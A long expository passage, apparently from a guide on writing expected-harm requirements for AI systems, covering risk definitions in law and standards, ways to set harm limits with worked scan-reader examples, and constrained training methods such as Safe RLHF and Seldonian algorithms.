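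The weight given to a false alarm depends on who is asked. Suppose that patients consider 10,000 needless follow-ups as bad as one death. The scan reader's 49,500 false alarms then add 4.95 to its 10.495 deaths, and the total of about 15.4 is over the limit of 12. The program that flags everything now scores about 109, so this weight also closes the earlier gap. A hospital that considers a needless follow-up a minor inconvenience would pass the same scan reader, and no measurement can settle that disagreement. *On the Meaning of AI Safety* (Habli, 2025) argues that the acceptability of a risk is a social matter and that the people affected, or representatives they trust, should take part in the decision. At the least, the requirement should name whoever chose the weights, so that others can challenge the choice.

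The problem is greater for harms such as discrimination or loss of privacy, which the AI Act also treats as risks. Teichmann's *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* notes that the Act has no numeric thresholds for them. The Act leaves some of the value choices to developers and relies on standards bodies and regulators to work out metrics and acceptable levels over time. Someone who writes an expected-harm requirement for a hiring or credit model today must therefore decide how heavily to weigh each harm and what limit to set, and justify both choices with little help from the law.

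### When the cost depends on the input

A single fatality rate of 2% also assumes that every missed cancer is equally likely to kill. Suppose a fifth of the cancers are aggressive and kill in 8% of cases when missed, while the rest grow slowly and kill in 0.5%. The average is still 2%. If the model misses both kinds at the same rate, its 500 misses still cause 10 deaths. If all 500 were aggressive, they would cause 40 deaths, though the model's sensitivity would still be 95%.

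The calculated minimum of 94.25% is valid only if the model's chance of making an error doesn't depend on how much harm the error would cause. If it does, the developer needs a separate target for each kind of case. A model that finds 97% of the aggressive cancers and 90% of the slow ones misses 860 in total, so its sensitivity is only 91.4% and it would fail the single target. But with the same number of false alarms as the original model, it causes fewer deaths, about 9.3.

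The National Academies recommend something similar for safety-critical systems in general. Developers divide the operating conditions into a catalogue of scenarios, such as a right turn across a pedestrian crossing or a merge onto an expressway. They require much lower error rates in the scenarios where errors do more harm, and testers check each scenario separately. The method depends on how complete the catalogue is, and completeness is harder to achieve for a self-driving car than for a warehouse robot because the car's environment is far less predictable.

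Sometimes the harm depends on who the person is. Varshney and Alemzadeh worked on a model for approving solar panel loans to poor people in rural India. The applications included surnames, which strongly indicate religion and caste there. Using surnames made the model a couple of percentage points more accurate but less fair. Under the usual loss function, which matches the lender's view, this change would count as an improvement, although society would consider it harmful. Removing the surname doesn't guarantee fairness, because other information in the application may be correlated with it.

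### Harm concentrated in one group

An average over everyone can stay within its limit while a small group bears much of the harm. Suppose that in the simpler scan reader example, with one fatality rate, 100,000 of the million scans come from an ethnic minority with the same cancer rate as everyone else. The model misses 200 of the minority's 1,000 cancers and 300 of the majority's 9,000. The totals are still 500 misses and 10.5 expected deaths, but expected deaths per 100,000 scans are more than five times as high for the minority (about 4.05) as for the majority (about 0.72).

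As a remedy, Varshney and Alemzadeh suggest limiting how much worse a protected group may fare (protected, that is, against discrimination, for instance by race or gender). They take the maximum ratio of 5/4 from the four-fifths rule, a test for indirect discrimination, turned upside down. If $X_p$ is the set of inputs from the protected group and $X_u$ the set from everyone else, their constraint amounts to

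$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[L \cdot \mathbf{1}\{X \in X_p\}\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[L \cdot \mathbf{1}\{X \in X_u\}\big]} \le \frac{5}{4},$$

where the loss $L$ may depend on the input as well as on the prediction and the correct answer.

Taken literally, this formula compares each group's total harm, because neither expected value is divided by the size of the group. The minority has about 4.05 expected deaths in total and the majority about 6.45. The ratio is 0.63, so the model passes easily. That can't be what they intended, since they introduce the constraint as one on the risk to members of each group. A requirement should use the average harm per person, or here per scan, within each group:

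$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[L \mid X \in X_p]}{\mathbb{E}[L \mid X \in X_u]} \le \frac{5}{4}.$$

The ratio is now about 5.7 and the model fails.

A ratio can't replace the overall limit, because a developer could also satisfy it by making the model worse for the majority. Raising the majority's deaths to 3.24 per 100,000 scans would bring the ratio down to 5/4 but cause about 23 more deaths a year, which the limit of 12 rules out. The ratio also has to be used carefully when groups differ in their underlying health. If cancer were twice as common in the minority, a model with the same error rates for everyone would cause almost twice as many deaths per scan in the minority as in the majority, and would exceed the allowed ratio. Whoever writes the requirement has to decide whether such a model is unfair or whether harm per cancer would be the better comparison.

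It is simpler to apply the limit to each group separately, for example 1.2 expected deaths per 100,000 scans. ISO/IEC similarly recommend estimating the risk to the affected user group and considering the different groups that use a product, especially vulnerable consumers. Either method protects only the groups that the requirement names, and a small group needs its own test set. Developers can also impose a group ratio during training, but the requirement has to define the ratio first.

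### Definitions in law and standards

Expected harm is probability multiplied by severity, but the definitions of risk now in force don't specify multiplication. Article 3(2) of the AI Act, as the European Commission publishes it, defines risk as a "combination" of the probability and severity of harm. Guide 51 uses almost identical wording, and the European Union's amendments of July 2026 did not change the Act's definition.

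Multiplying likelihood by severity is only one way to combine them. One could also rank hazards on a grid with likelihood along one side and severity along the other, or set a maximum probability for each level of severity. The guide's first edition simply listed the probable rate of harm and its degree of severity. The *Risk Lexicon*, a glossary from the British product safety regulator OPSS, defines risk as "a function of" the level of a hazard and the likelihood that it will cause harm, which leaves the method of combination at least as open.

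The difference can decide whether a system passes. Suppose that each year one fault in the scan reader has a 1 in 100 chance of killing one patient, and another has a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing 100. Each adds 0.01 expected deaths per year, so the template treats them alike. A regulator who combines probability and severity in a grid may accept the first fault and reject the second. ISO/IEC write that the tolerable risk of a hazardous event is determined in order to state what is acceptable for both probability and severity, which a limit on their product alone doesn't do. Meeting an expected-harm requirement is therefore useful evidence about risk as the Act and the guide define it, but it may not be enough to comply with either.

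In practice the definitions are closer than this suggests. Habli describes risk, technically, as the product of likelihood and severity. *Safety*, a chapter in a textbook from Carnegie Mellon University, reports that risk managers typically rank hazards by the same product, although rough categories such as "unlikely" and "severe" are usually enough to decide which hazard to address first. The template needs numbers, because rough categories can't be added up and compared with a limit such as 12.

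Guide 51 also divides the probability of harm into three parts, which match the scan reader's calculation. The first is exposure to the hazard, which is the 1% of scans that show a cancer the model could miss. The second is the hazardous event, in which the model misses the cancer. This has a probability of 5% and is the only factor that depends on the model. The third is the chance of avoiding or limiting the harm. After a miss, 98% of patients survive and 2% die. Multiplying 0.01 by 0.05 by 0.02 gives 10 deaths per million scans.

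A contract should name the definition of risk it relies on. The IET's *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024) points out that ISO also has a broader definition, the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". A supplier whose contract refers only to "risk as defined by ISO" could reasonably choose either one.

### Requirements for the whole system

Two of those three factors lie outside the model, so a requirement on the model alone can be too strict or too weak. The chapter *Safety* firmly holds that a machine-learned model can't be unsafe by itself, since it does harm only through equipment it controls or people who act on its output. The IET likewise attributes functional safety to the whole system, from the sensor through the software to whatever carries out the action.

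Suppose a radiologist looks again at the scans the model passes as healthy and finds 40% of the missed cancers. Misses fall from 500 to 300, and expected deaths fall to about 6.5. With this second reader, a model with a sensitivity of only 90.4% would meet the limit of 12. Paying for the second reading may be cheaper than collecting the data for a better model. The National Academies describe choosing an accuracy target as this kind of trade-off between the cost of data, the error rate and the cost of dealing with errors elsewhere in the design.

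Doctors can also make the result worse. The model raises 59,000 alarms a year, and only about one in six correctly identifies a cancer. If busy doctors start to distrust the alarms and dismiss 5% of the correct ones, another 475 patients go untreated, and expected deaths rise to about 20. The model still meets its sensitivity target in every test, so the breach would show up only if the requirement covered the whole screening process, including the doctors.

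A more reliable component can increase the harm from an accident. *Safety* borrows an example from the safety researcher Nancy Leveson, in which engineers thicken the walls of a tank of flammable gas. The tank bursts less often, but when it does, the pressure is higher and the explosion is worse. A valve that releases gas at high pressure may make the tank safer, even with thinner walls. Expected harm would reflect this difference, as long as the requirement covers the tank and the valve together and counts the size of the explosion as well as the number of bursts.

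There is still a case for component targets, because the company that supplies the model can't control how doctors respond to it and needs something to test before the hospital installs it. The 94.25% target is useful for this if someone derives it from the limit for the whole system and writes down the assumptions, such as the cancer rate and how doctors act on alarms. If any of these assumptions changes, the target has to change too.

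General-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, make this derivation much harder. Habli notes that their developers often deliberately avoid specifying a purpose or context, while the organisations that use them often lack the access to the model and its data needed to estimate the likelihood of harm. Although nobody can specify the operating conditions for every possible use, a hospital that uses such a model to summarise scan reports can specify them for that task. It then needs the supplier's cooperation to test the model. The European Union's amended Act requires the provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of a model inside it to specify the necessary information and technical access in a written agreement. That agreement is also a sensible place to record the component targets.

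## Setting the limit

The health authority allowed the scan reader 12 expected deaths per million scans, but the template doesn't include a reason for choosing 12 rather than 6 or 24. There are four common ways to choose the limit. The authority can compare the system with whatever it replaces, take a small fraction of the risk people already face, weigh the cost of more safety against the benefit, or require the operator to reduce harm as far as is reasonably practicable. These methods can produce very different limits for the same system.

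### Comparing with what the system replaces

Before the model was introduced, radiologists read the scans alone. If they missed 6% of the 10,000 cancers and wrongly flagged 4% of the 990,000 healthy scans, they caused about 12.4 expected deaths a year at the same fatality rates. The authority could round this down to 12 and make that the model's limit. Patients would then have little reason to think they were safer when radiologists read the scans alone.

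The main weakness of this method is that the limit inherits the faults of the earlier practice. If the radiologists had been overworked and missed 12% of cancers, the same reasoning would have produced a limit of about 24. The method also cannot set a limit for a system that does something nobody did before.

Regulators of driverless vehicles mostly set the limit by comparison. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) defines "unreasonable risk" as an overall risk higher than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. Manufacturers must define their own acceptance criteria, considering accident data, the performance of competent and careful drivers, and the state of the technology.

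A footnote to that rule suggests a figure of $10^{-7}$ fatalities per hour of operation, or one death per 10 million hours, based on EU accident data for buses, coaches, trucks and cars. This has the form of an expected-harm limit, with deaths as the harm and an hour of operation as the exposure. But the European Commission calls the figure indicative, and a manufacturer may use another metric if it can show that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) added rules for automated valet parking and left the footnote unchanged. For valet parking, the approval authority sets the pass and fail criteria, which is sounder than letting the manufacturer choose its own.

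The United Nations adopted global rules for automated driving in June 2026, and officials expect them to take effect in January 2027, according to The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. An automated vehicle must match or exceed a competent human driver (UN News, 2026), but the rules don't express this standard as a number. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) says the draft relies on a "safety case", a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough to sell. A session report on GlobalAutoRegs says the drafts depend more on safety management and monitoring in use than on strict pass or fail criteria.

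The limit depends heavily on which human drivers serve as the standard. If drunk or reckless drivers accounted for 10% of driving hours and half of all road deaths, careful drivers would account for 90% of the hours and the other half of the deaths, so they would cause deaths at only about 56% of the overall hourly rate. A manufacturer that compared its cars with all drivers would then get a limit nearly twice as high as one that compared them with careful drivers. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* quotes the UN draft as using the stricter standard, which requires at least the level of a "competent and careful human driver".

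A limit per hour also allows more deaths as fleets grow. China and the United States had about 8,000 robotaxis in 2025, and the International Energy Agency forecasts between 700,000 and three million worldwide by 2035, according to The Korea Herald. If each runs ten hours a day, the EU's figure would allow about 3 deaths a year for the 2025 fleet and about 1,100 for three million vehicles. That may be acceptable if the robotaxis replace human drivers who would have killed more people. If they mostly add trips people would not otherwise have taken, the comparison with human drivers no longer justifies the added deaths.

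### Taking a fraction of background risk

The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's safety goals limit the risk from a nuclear power plant relative to the risks its neighbours already face. Reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to an average neighbour's risk of prompt death from other accidents, and the plant should add no more than 0.1% to the risk of dying of cancer from other causes. If other accidents kill about 1 person in 2,000 each year, the first goal allows an annual risk of 1 in 2 million, or 0.05 expected deaths a year among 100,000 neighbours.

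These goals limit the probability of death for an average person, so an analyst must multiply that probability by the number of people to get expected deaths. The goals also influence individual plants only indirectly. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024), which draws on limits from other industries, quotes the commission as using the goals to judge whether plants in general need new requirements.

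This method is attractive because an extra risk far smaller than those of ordinary life seems too small to worry about. Its main weakness is that neither the choice of background nor the fraction has an obvious justification. Suppose the million people who have scans each face a 1% chance of dying from any cause during the year. That amounts to 10,000 deaths, so a limit of 0.1% allows 10, which the model narrowly exceeds with 10.5. If the authority instead counts only deaths from accidents, and there are 500 of these, the limit is 0.5. Both the model and the radiologists far exceed that, so the authority would have to stop screening altogether, although screening finds thousands of cancers a year.

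The example shows that a limit set as a fraction of background risk does not account for what people gain. Such a limit suits a nuclear plant's neighbours better, because they bear the risk whether or not they use the plant's electricity. Small fractions can also add up. If a thousand systems each added 0.1% of background risk to the same people, their risk would double.

### Weighing cost against benefit

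An authority can also work out the cost of saving more lives. Suppose the scan reader's developer could prevent 2 of the 10.5 expected deaths by buying more training data for $10 million a year, or $5 million per death prevented. A further quality check would cost $20 million a year and prevent one more death. If the authority values preventing a death at $10 million, the data is worth buying and the check is not, so the limit should be 8.5 expected deaths.

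This method accounts for both the costs and benefits of safety measures, but the result depends heavily on the price put on a life. At $4 million per death, neither measure is worthwhile and the limit stays at 10.5, while at $25 million both are worthwhile and the limit falls to 7.5. The calculation also requires knowing in advance what each measure costs and how many deaths it prevents, which is difficult for a new kind of system.

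Adding up costs and benefits can hide who bears the harm. A measure that protects a few hundred frail patients may look expensive compared with one that protects thousands of healthy ones, even if each frail patient faces a much higher risk. Regulators sometimes correct for this. Koessler and colleagues mention that U.S. oil and gas facilities must meet stricter thresholds for particularly vulnerable groups in places such as schools, hospitals and prisons.

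### As low as reasonably practicable

The idea of keeping risk "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP, comes from Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974. It favours safety, because an operator typically has to keep adding safety measures until the cost of the next one is "grossly disproportionate" to its benefit. If "grossly" means three times the benefit, the scan reader's developer must pay for any measure that costs up to $30 million per death prevented. The quality check, at $20 million, now becomes compulsory, and expected deaths fall to 7.5.

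But if the developer's lawyers argue that one and a half times is already grossly disproportionate, the ceiling is $15 million and the check remains optional. The vagueness of "grossly" is the method's main weakness. Koessler and colleagues report that critics also say the method encourages harmful risk aversion and stifles innovation. What is practicable also changes with technology and prices, so ALARP alone can't supply the limit that the template leaves blank.

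Many industries therefore apply ALARP (as low as reasonably practicable) between two risk thresholds. According to Koessler and colleagues, British nuclear regulators consider a member of the public's risk of death unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Between those thresholds, operators have to reduce the risk where they reasonably can.

The same arrangement would work for the scan reader. The authority could set the limit at 12 because the radiologists did about that well, and separately require the developer to make any improvement whose cost isn't grossly disproportionate. The comparison gives inspectors a number to check, and the ALARP duty prevents the developer from stopping at 12 when a cheap measure would save two more lives. This combination is probably the best one for a system that replaces a reasonably safe one.

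### Launch and aviation limits

The clearest expected-harm requirement now in force applies to rockets. *Safety criteria*, in the U.S. government's online edition of its regulations (the eCFR), allows a launch only if the expected number of public casualties is no more than 0.0001. For 10,000 launches at this limit, the expected total would be one casualty. The rule counts only deaths and serious injuries as casualties, so it also sets a severity threshold.

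The rule fills in nearly every blank of the template:

- **Operating conditions:** for an orbital launch, the flight from liftoff until the vehicle enters orbit.
- **Harm:** casualties among the public, excluding people in aircraft and personnel of neighbouring operations, who have limits of their own.
- **Exposure:** one launch.
- **Limit:** 0.0001 expected casualties.
- **Confidence:** no percentage, but the analysis must be statistically valid, and its results must be consistent with past mishaps and tests or more conservative.

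The operator has to add up the risks from falling debris, toxic gas and distant blast waves. The FAA, the U.S. regulator that licenses launches, adopted this combined limit in 2016. If the same limit applied to each hazard separately, an operator could comply and still reach three times the intended total. The 2016 rule set separate limits for launch and reentry, so a mission that includes both can cause up to 0.0002 expected casualties and still comply.

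A second limit protects individuals. No member of the public may face more than a 1 in a million chance of becoming a casualty per launch. Picture a rocket that passes over a town of 1,000 people and exposes each of them to a chance of 1 in 2 million. Everyone is within the individual limit, but the expected number of casualties is 0.0005, five times what the rule allows. A farmer living alone under the flight path with a chance of 1 in 20,000 presents the opposite case. The expected number is only 0.00005, so the total is acceptable, but the farmer's own risk is 50 times too high. An authority that wants to protect both the town and the farmer needs both limits. (A separate provision in the launch rule deals with severe accidents.)

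Aviation's best-known figure limits how often a class of failure occurs, regardless of how many people are on board. Koessler and colleagues quote U.S. guidance from 1988 under which the probability of failures that would prevent "continued safe flight and landing" should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour. If an airliner carrying 400 people and a small plane carrying 10 both exactly met this limit, and such a failure always killed everyone on board, the expected harm per flight hour would be 40 times higher for the airliner. An engineer who uses the same figure for another type of system therefore has to consider how much harm a failure of that system would cause.

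| Rule | Figure | What it limits |
|---|---|---|
| U.S. rocket launches | 0.0001 casualties per launch | Expected harm |
| U.S. aircraft | 1 in a billion per flight hour | Probability of a class of failure |
| U.S. nuclear safety goals | 0.1% of background risk | Probability of death for an average neighbour |
| British nuclear plants | 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million per plant-year | Probability of death for a member of the public |
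| EU automated driving | 1 death per 10 million hours | Expected harm, but only as an indicative figure |
| UN automated driving | None | Performance compared with a competent and careful driver |

### Risk thresholds for general-purpose AI

Each system in the table performs a specific task. The most capable general-purpose models, often called frontier AI, can perform many tasks, including ones their developers never intended. Koessler and colleagues ask whether limits on risk could still guide decisions about these models, such as whether to train or release one.

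They distinguish between two kinds of limit. A risk threshold states how likely and how severe a harm may be. It could be an expected value, or a set of probabilities for harms of different sizes, which they find more common in regulation, at least for deaths. A capability threshold states what a model must not be able to do without additional safeguards, such as giving useful instructions for acquiring a biological weapon. (Some laws also use the amount of computation spent on training a model, but this is such a rough indicator of harm that Koessler and colleagues would use it only to decide which models need closer examination.)

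A capability is only one cause of harm. Two equally capable models can carry very different risks if one is open to anybody and the other only to a few hospitals, or if many more criminals want to misuse one of them. A risk threshold takes such differences into account. It also lets a company compare the harm from cyberattacks and from weapons in the same unit, such as expected deaths, and spend its safety budget where it prevents the most harm, though Koessler and colleagues concede that risk estimates alone would allow this comparison. A threshold adds a commitment, because a company that has already written down how much risk is too much will find it harder to decide, after seeing an estimate, that the estimate is acceptable.

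However, they acknowledge that estimating the risks from AI is extremely hard, that a model can do good as well as harm, and that a company with a risk threshold has a reason to produce low estimates. Someone also has to decide how far benefits can offset harms, how much the cost of safeguards should count, and how to handle uncertainty in all of these.

For now they recommend a compromise in which a company defines risk thresholds, uses them to help set capability thresholds, and then relies mainly on the capability thresholds to make decisions. A risk model links the two kinds of threshold by describing the steps from a model's capabilities to actual harm.

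In an invented example, a company decides that its model may cause at most one additional expected death a year through attacks on hospital computers. It estimates that criminals make five serious attempts a year and that a successful attack kills 20 people. If all five succeeded, 100 people would die, so the model may raise the chance of success by at most one percentage point. The company then looks for the level of hacking skill at which a model would give attackers that much help, and makes that level its capability threshold, which testers can check for before release.

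The estimates are the weak point. If the number of attempts and the number of deaths could each be ten times higher or lower, the permitted increase in the chance of success could be anywhere from 0.01 to 100 percentage points, and a limit of 100 points restricts nothing. Switching to a capability threshold doesn't remove this uncertainty, because the company used the same estimates to choose the threshold. But outsiders can repeat a capability test, and the company can't pass it simply by assuming fewer criminals. The recommendation is therefore sensible as long as the company publishes its risk model and revises the threshold when the estimates change, since a threshold set when five gangs were active may be far too lenient when there are fifty.

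Koessler and colleagues want risk thresholds to inform decisions, but not determine them, until risk estimates become more reliable. They think regulators have the most legitimacy to define the thresholds, because the public bears much of the harm.

### What experts told the OECD and Oxford

The Centre for the Governance of AI, the OECD and researchers at Oxford asked experts about such thresholds in late 2024. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reports the answers of 166 of the 379 people invited, along with the results of a public consultation. Participants generally agreed that neither companies nor governments should set thresholds alone, and that outsiders should be able to verify them. They also agreed that reliable methods for estimating risk are lacking and that companies may underestimate risks, deliberately or not, to stay below a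 threshold.

The survey participants didn't agree on how to justify a particular threshold. The questionnaire included several of the approaches described above, such as cost-benefit analysis and figures from other industries, as well as expert opinion and people's preferences. Schuett and colleagues didn't ask whether thresholds were appropriate, so the survey can't show whether experts want them. They warn that their questions may have implied that thresholds were appropriate. Some participants raised doubts about this anyway.

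The OECD and the UK AI Security Institute also discussed risk thresholds with people from the nuclear and aviation industries at the AI Action Summit. Their account, also titled *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, gives two reasons why those industries' probabilities are hard to copy. Frontier models are new and constantly changing, with few past incidents to learn from, and they have no single purpose. Others at the meeting objected that nuclear power was new too when people began to discuss thresholds for it.

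That objection is partly right. Rasmussen's team had no major releases to count in 1975 either, but it could estimate their probability from the failure rates of pumps and valves, and a language model has no such parts. The comparison with nuclear power is more convincing for a model with one well-defined task, such as reading scans, than for a general-purpose model.

### What developers and the EU have committed to

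At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 companies promised to define thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable. They could base these thresholds on capabilities, estimates of risk or other factors. By June, three of them, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, had published policies with thresholds, and Koessler and colleagues found that all three used capabilities. OpenAI called its levels "risk thresholds" but defined them by what a model can do, not by the probability and severity of harm. The three companies mostly considered whether a capability could cause large-scale harm and gave less attention to how likely that was, though at least one planned to include likelihood later.

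Google had also promised in 2018 to proceed with a risky application only where it believed the benefits "substantially outweigh the risks". Koessler and colleagues count this as a risk threshold, but a very vague one. The word "substantially" has the same weakness as "acceptable" in the template.

Capability levels remain the usual approach. OpenAI was still sorting its models into levels such as "High" and "Critical" in September 2026. The European Commission published the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Developers who sign it agree to define measurable tiers for each major risk in terms of a model's capabilities. They choose where each tier begins and may add estimates of risk.

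The code contains no numerical limit on expected harm, and as of October 2026 no major developer is publicly known to have committed to one. A hospital that wants such a limit for a general-purpose model has to set it for its own use of the model, for example by comparing the model's summaries of scan reports with summaries written by the hospital's doctors.

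## Training and calibrating a model to keep within the limit

Once a health authority has set a limit of 12 expected deaths per million scans, the developer has to produce a model that meets it. Ordinary training minimizes the average loss regardless of the limit. Researchers have found ways to apply the limit during training, in a test that decides whether to release the trained model, and when choosing how cautiously a finished model should act.

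### Why minimising average loss does not enforce a limit

Counting errors can favour the more harmful model, as it did with the two models that screened moles. A program that never flags a scan makes 10,000 errors per million scans, fewer than the scan reader's 50,000, but causes 200 expected deaths.

Counting deaths instead of errors would correct this ranking, but training would then favour models with fewer expected deaths no matter how many false alarms they raise. Suppose the developer rules out models with too many false alarms, and the fewest expected deaths among those left is 15. Training would return the model with 15 expected deaths even if the limit were lower.

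A common compromise is to reward accuracy and subtract a penalty for harm. In *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2019) object that choosing the size of the penalty takes expert knowledge or extra data analysis. Even with a penalty, training on limited data can return a harmful model. The developer also can't simply exclude harmful models in advance. For example, when a neural network controls a robot, the developer usually can't tell which possible networks would make the robot hurt someone.

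### Constraints during training

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error, giving it a numerical reward for good results. The program's rule for choosing actions is its policy. Researchers usually describe the setting as a Markov decision process, in which the current situation and the chosen action determine the probabilities of what happens next. A constrained Markov decision process adds a cost for harmful results and a limit on its expected total. If $R$ is the total reward in one run, $C$ the total cost and $d$ the limit, the task is to find the policy $\pi$ that solves

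$$\max_\pi \mathbb{E}[R] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[C] \le d.$$

The usual way to solve this is to combine both parts in a single expression, the Lagrangian:

$$\mathcal{L}(\pi,\lambda) = \mathbb{E}[R] - \lambda\,(\mathbb{E}[C]-d), \qquad \lambda \ge 0.$$

The multiplier $\lambda$ is the penalty per unit of expected harm. Training alternates between improving the policy with $\lambda$ fixed and updating $\lambda$. The multiplier rises when expected harm is above $d$ and falls when it is below $d$, though never below zero.

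Suppose a fleet of delivery robots earns $12v$ when it travels at $v$ km/h and causes $v^2$ lost days a year, and the limit is 9 lost days a year. The Lagrangian is $12v - \lambda(v^2 - 9)$, which is largest at $v = 6/\lambda$.

| Multiplier | Best speed (km/h) | Lost days a year | Next change in the multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 36 | Rises |
| 2 | 3 | 9 | None |
| 3 | 2 | 4 | Falls |

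If a developer had fixed the penalty at 1, the fleet would have caused four times the permitted harm. The adjustable multiplier reaches 2 without anyone having to calculate that value, but the fleet exceeds the limit until then, which is a serious problem if the robots are learning on real pavements.

Many constrained decision processes also discount the future, so that each step counts slightly less than the one before. With a discount of 1% per step, a death at step 100 counts as about 0.37 of a death. A discounted limit therefore differs from the limit in the template unless the requirement includes discounting.

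A model that meets the constraint on average can still exceed $d$ in a single run. The delivery robot from the first example would exactly meet a limit of 1 lost day per year, even though 100 days are lost in a year with a broken leg.

### Safe RLHF

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) applied constrained reinforcement learning to language models in *Safe RLHF*. They built on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of replies, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model learns to write replies that the reward model scores highly. If each reply gets only a single score, a helpful answer to a dangerous question can score higher than a refusal.

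Dai and colleagues therefore asked people to judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately, and to label a reply safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories. They trained a reward model on the helpfulness judgements and a cost model on the harmlessness judgements. The cost model gives harmful replies positive scores and harmless ones negative scores.

They first wrote the requirement as a cost of at most zero for every possible reply. Since this is very hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, they relaxed it to a limit on the average cost. Their limit was 0 in the first round of training and −3 in the second and third. (Their symbol $d$ has the opposite sign from the one above.) After each step they updated the multiplier by

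$$\ln \lambda_{\text{new}} = \ln \lambda + a\,\lambda\,(\text{average cost} - \text{limit}),$$

where $a$ sets the size of the change. In the second round $\lambda$ started at 0.5 and $a$ was 0.04. An average cost of −1 would have been 2 above the limit and raised $\lambda$ to about 0.52, while an average of −5 would have lowered it to about 0.48.

Dai and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B, a small chat model, in this way. Human labellers judged 53.08% of the original model's replies to the test prompts harmful, compared with 2.45% of the final model's. People also rated the final model as more helpful. The team also tried replacing the adjustable multiplier with seven fixed penalties between 0.01 and 100. The extreme values improved one goal at the expense of the other, and even the middle values of 1 and 2 did worse than the multiplier.

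This is good evidence that the method reduces harmful replies, but it doesn't measure expected harm in a real unit, because a cost of −3 is a score that can't be converted into injuries or money. The test prompts were also chosen largely to provoke harmful replies, so 2.45% is not the rate in ordinary use. The cost model also makes mistakes. A version trained on data from all three rounds correctly classified replies as safe or unsafe about 86% of the time.

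Negative costs can offset positive ones, so a model can also meet a limit on average cost by being extremely polite to one user while harming another. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call this "safety compensation" in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. In their example, one reply has a cost of −10 and another has a cost of 5. The average is −2.5, which satisfies a limit of zero, although the second reply is unsafe.

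To fix this, Peng and colleagues replace every negative cost with zero before averaging, so the average in the example becomes 2.5. The new average equals expected harm with a severity threshold of zero, which makes it closer to Varshney's definition than the average in Safe RLHF. They then limit this average to zero, which is equivalent to requiring every reply to be safe. They accept that this may be impossible to achieve fully, and in practice their method penalises unsafe replies more heavily.

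One experiment began with a model whose average cost was already within the limit, although nearly half its replies were unsafe. Further training with the ordinary constraint made the model no safer, because the constraint was already met and so the multiplier did not rise. Training with the corrected cost reduced the number of unsafe replies.

### Later versions of Safe RLHF

Some later work makes the method less resource-intensive or easier to apply. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) points out that Safe RLHF requires training a reward model, a cost model and the language model, which takes a lot of memory and computation. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the language model unchanged and weighs reward against cost while the model generates a reply.

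Other papers supply mathematical guarantees. *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that earlier methods had only experimental support. It treats a conversation as a continuing series of exchanges, discounting later ones, and proves that its two algorithms approach the best policy at a known rate. The proof concerns the search for a policy, so it can't show that the human judgements behind the costs were sound.

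*Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) addresses harm during training, such as when the robots drove too fast while the multiplier was still rising. It requires every policy run during training to satisfy the constraints, including slightly altered policies run only to collect feedback, and proves that they all do with high probability. For a system that learns from real users, this is a better requirement than one that covers only the finished model.

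*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) replaces the limit on average cost with a comparison between the model's whole distribution of costs and that of a reference model. It reports that this produces less harmful replies than methods based on averages do. But any faults in the reference model become part of the standard, just as the mistakes of overworked radiologists would if a limit were based on their work.

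Much of this research relies on the same sources to judge harm. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, measures harmfulness with the cost model from the Safe RLHF project. If that model fails to detect a type of harm, every system trained against it may fail to avoid that harm, and their average costs will still appear acceptable.

### Releasing a model only if it passes a test

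A constraint in training still leaves open whether the finished model satisfies it on new cases. Thomas and colleagues answer this by making a test part of the algorithm. They call such algorithms Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's novel *Foundation*. Each one must satisfy

$$\Pr\big(g(a(D)) \le 0\big) \ge 1-\delta,$$

where $D$ is the data, $a(D)$ is the model that the algorithm returns, and $g$ measures unwanted behaviour. For an expected-harm requirement, $g$ is the model's expected harm minus the limit. With $\delta = 0.05$, the algorithm may return a model that breaks the limit for at most 5% of the data sets it could have received.

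Thomas and colleagues divide the work between two people. The user, who might be a doctor with no training in statistics, chooses $g$ and $\delta$. The algorithm's designer must make sure that the inequality holds.

The algorithm splits the data in two. It uses one part to find a promising candidate and the other to calculate an upper confidence bound on the candidate's expected harm. If the bound is within the limit, the algorithm returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns "no solution found".

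Suppose the limit for the delivery robot is 1 lost day per year, and a candidate breaks 80 legs in 10,000 simulated years. The average is 0.8 lost days per year, and a standard approximation puts the 95% upper bound at about 0.95, so the algorithm returns the candidate. With 20 broken legs in 2,500 years, the average is the same but the bound is about 1.09, so the algorithm returns no solution. The candidate may well be safe, but 2,500 simulated years are not enough to establish that at the 95% level.

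An algorithm that always had to return a solution could not meet its guarantee when data are scarce. *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017), an earlier version of the proposal, suggests going back to the existing system when the algorithm finds no solution. It also notes that an algorithm that never found one would technically be Seldonian, though useless. The existing system isn't necessarily safe, however. If the overworked radiologists cause 24 expected deaths, going back to them exposes patients to twice the expected harm that the limit allows.

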